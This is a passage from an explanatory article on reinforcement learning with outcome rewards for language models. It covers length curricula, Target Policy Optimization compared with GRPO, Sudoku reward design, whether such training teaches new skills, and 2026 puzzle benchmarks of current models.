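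This works well only if the lengths are close enough. When the next length is much greater, the model has to become almost perfect on the shorter questions before the longer ones provide a useful slope. By then 1 − Δ is tiny, so the shorter questions hardly change the model. Huang and colleagues prove that training then goes through long plateaus, each followed by a sudden jump.

They saw the same pattern in experiments. With outcome rewards and a puzzle of 96 states, the small transformer learned lists of 5 moves but made almost no progress when it trained only on lists of 15 or 45. Training on 5, 15 and 45 together allowed it to move on to longer lists. With 5 and 35, the longer lists stayed near zero throughout. (The moves in this puzzle have the same effect in any order, which the proof rules out, though Huang and colleagues expect little difference at these lengths.)

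They also trained larger models to multiply two numbers with the same number of digits. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained on three- or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates on five-digit numbers. When the training set included every length from three to nine digits, the model learned one length after another. When the set included only three-, six- and nine-digit numbers, it never solved the nine-digit problems.

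This seems to conflict with the finding that easier problems hinder harder ones. The results probably differ because four-digit multiplication uses the same steps as five-digit multiplication, while an easy maths problem may have nothing in common with a hard one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they vary only the length of a solution, and that hard problems may also require skills that easy ones don't.

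### Getting more from each success

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) changes how a model learns once a group contains a success. The method, TPO, calculates how much of the group's total probability each answer should have. It multiplies each answer's current share by eᵘ, where u is the advantage divided by the standard deviation, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In a group of eight equally likely answers with one success, the correct answer's target share is 75%, up from 12.5%. Training moves the policy towards these shares and stops when it reaches them. GRPO has no such stopping point, and in Kaddour's experiments it kept changing the policy after its results had levelled off.

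In one test, models had to reverse a string that used only two symbols, and they got a reward only if the whole string was correct. TPO and GRPO sampled eight answers per string and PPO sampled one. The table shows the share of strings with at least one mistake after training.

| String length | TPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.9% | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 27.6% | 26.3% |
| 9 | 6.1% | 30.0% | 90.6% |
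| 10 | 7.4% | 50.4% | Over 95% |

When all methods had the same total number of attempts, TPO's error for strings of length 10 rose to 19.0%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. Part of the gap depends on how many times GRPO reuses each batch of answers. For strings of length 8 and groups of 32, GRPO's error ranged from 1.1% to 37.6% as this number changed, while TPO's error stayed below 2.3%.

TPO can't learn until the policy happens to produce a correct answer. In that setting, a random answer is correct once in 256 attempts on average, and about 90% of groups had no correct answer at the start. For these groups, the target is the same as the current policy, so they provide no training signal.

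However, removing such groups altogether raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%. Kaddour attributes this to the program using each batch several times. After the successful groups have changed the policy, the others pull it back towards its earlier state, which keeps training stable but provides no information about which answers are better.

Results with larger models were mixed. When trained with TPO, Qwen3-1.7B learned to colour graphs, scoring about 0.96 on its training problems, but with GRPO it stayed near zero for 300 updates. On school maths problems, both methods ended at about 85% to 87%.

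### Outcome and local rewards on Sudoku

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, trained language models on 4 × 4 Sudoku with an outcome reward and a local one. The outcome reward is 1 for a solved grid and 0 otherwise. The local reward for the agent that fills in the grid is the sum of three parts:

- 0.1 if the answer has the right format
- 0.1 if no digit appears twice in a row, column or block
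- 0.8 times the share of the grid's 16 cells that the agent filled in this turn

In the example puzzle from the previous section, the rules allowed a 1 or a 2 in one cell, but only the 1 was correct. Filling in just that cell earns 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8/16 = 0.25 with either digit. The local reward therefore encourages the agent to fill in the grid legally, and only the outcome reward depends on whether the digit is correct.

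Zhao and colleagues compared a single agent with a pair: one agent wrote and ran code, and the other checked the results and chose the moves. They also tested 6 × 6 Sokoban, where even the shared reward was dense because it grew with the fraction of boxes on targets. The table gives success rates for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Setup | Sudoku, 1.7B | Sudoku, 8B | Sokoban, 1.7B | Sokoban, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
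| One agent, untrained | 7% | 48% | 0% | 9% |
| One agent, GRPO | 29% | 54% | 3% | 14% |
| Two agents, untrained | 69% | 72% | 0% | 16% |
| Two agents, GRPO | 87% | 99% | 1% | 30% |
| Two agents, new method | 99% | 99.5% | 10% | 96% |

The new method compares only answers that the same agent gave in the same position. If it compared answers from different positions, an answer could look good only because its position was easier. The method samples four answers at each turn and continues the game from the best one.

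All the trained agents in the table received both rewards, so their scores don't show how much the local reward contributed. The effect of adding a second agent and the ability to run code is clearer. On the smaller model, these additions raised the Sudoku score by 62 points without any training, while training the single agent raised it by 22. Zhao and colleagues found from the agents' conversations that the coding agent learned to write standard search programs. Much of the success in the last row may therefore come from a program, written by the language model, that searches through positions.

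### New solutions or better odds

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that training on right-or-wrong rewards makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, but doesn't teach it to solve new problems. Their main evidence, as Clay and colleagues describe it, is that trained models do better than the original models when given only a few attempts per problem, but the original models catch up as the number of attempts grows.

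For example, suppose a model solves each problem in a set on 5% of its attempts. After training, it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its single-attempt score has risen from 5% to 50%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the original model solves 99.9% of the set, while the trained one still solves 50%.

A higher score after training is weak evidence that a model has learned from the reward, because scores can rise even when the reward is unrelated to the model's answers. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 maths questions with random rewards, and its maths scores went up. They think the training reinforced the answers the model already preferred, which were often correct. Under similar training, another model, OLMo 3, saw its score on school maths problems fall from 86% to about 32%.

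By contrast, Qu and colleagues' model improved both with one attempt and with 16, on problems it had previously failed 128 times in a row. The model therefore got better with few attempts without getting worse with more, at least up to 16. The result doesn't show what would happen with thousands of attempts, when the original model might also solve many of these problems.

The multiplication experiment is harder to explain as just a change in odds. A model that made no progress when trained only on five-digit problems learned to solve them when it also practised shorter and longer ones. It probably already knew the individual steps, as Huang and colleagues assume of the model in their proof, but had to learn to combine them reliably over a longer calculation. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on problems just beyond what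 a model could already do.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so one can describe any improvement as raising the probability of an existing answer. In practice, that probability must be high enough for training to find the answer. Training on outcome rewards can teach a model to combine familiar steps into long solutions if it includes problems of intermediate difficulty. There is much less evidence that it can teach a step the model never takes, and in Clay and colleagues' experiments, models that started with a success rate of zero did not improve.

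### Direct answers and written programs in 2026

Current language models' scores on these puzzles depend heavily on whether the model has to work out the answer itself or can write a program to do it. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 on direct answers in April 2026. Each model tried 200 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme and 200 from Maze-Hard, a set of 30 × 30 mazes in which the task is to find a shortest path. None of the models solved any of the puzzles.

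In October the same paper tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on 50 puzzles from each set. On Sudoku-Extreme, Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of output tokens on 14 puzzles, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol hit provider errors on 6 and 11, sometimes after as long as 52 minutes. The three models therefore solved at most 36, 44 and 39 puzzles respectively. Provider errors are weak evidence about a model's ability, so the two GPT models might have exceeded those limits without them. All three almost always solved the hard version of another puzzle, Snowflake, in under a minute.

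Feedback from a conventional solver also helps. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) gave models images of Sudokus and guided their answers with a program that checks how well a set of constraints fits together. This feedback improved the results of all three models when they worked one step at a time, and GPT-5.5 improved the most. But the solver did part of the reasoning, so the improved results measure the model and solver together.

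The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* compared how well several models could write a Rubik's Cube solver without existing cube software. Two versions of Sakana's Fugu system and one of three unnamed leading models wrote programs that solved every test cube. The other two models' programs crashed before solving any. The lighter Fugu version's solver took 1.9 seconds per cube, about 35 times faster than the stronger version's, but its solutions were about 1.4 moves longer on average.

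To write such a program, a model needs the rules of the cube and a way to search through its positions. The program then finds each cube's solution, whereas GPT-2 had to work out solutions itself, for much shorter scrambles. Sudoku-Extreme would also be easy for a model that could write and run a conventional solver.

Neither kind of test involves much exploration, because the models know the rules and the goal from the start. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the original problem, because its environments are unfamiliar and a player has to learn what the actions do by trying them. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions there than the human baseline.
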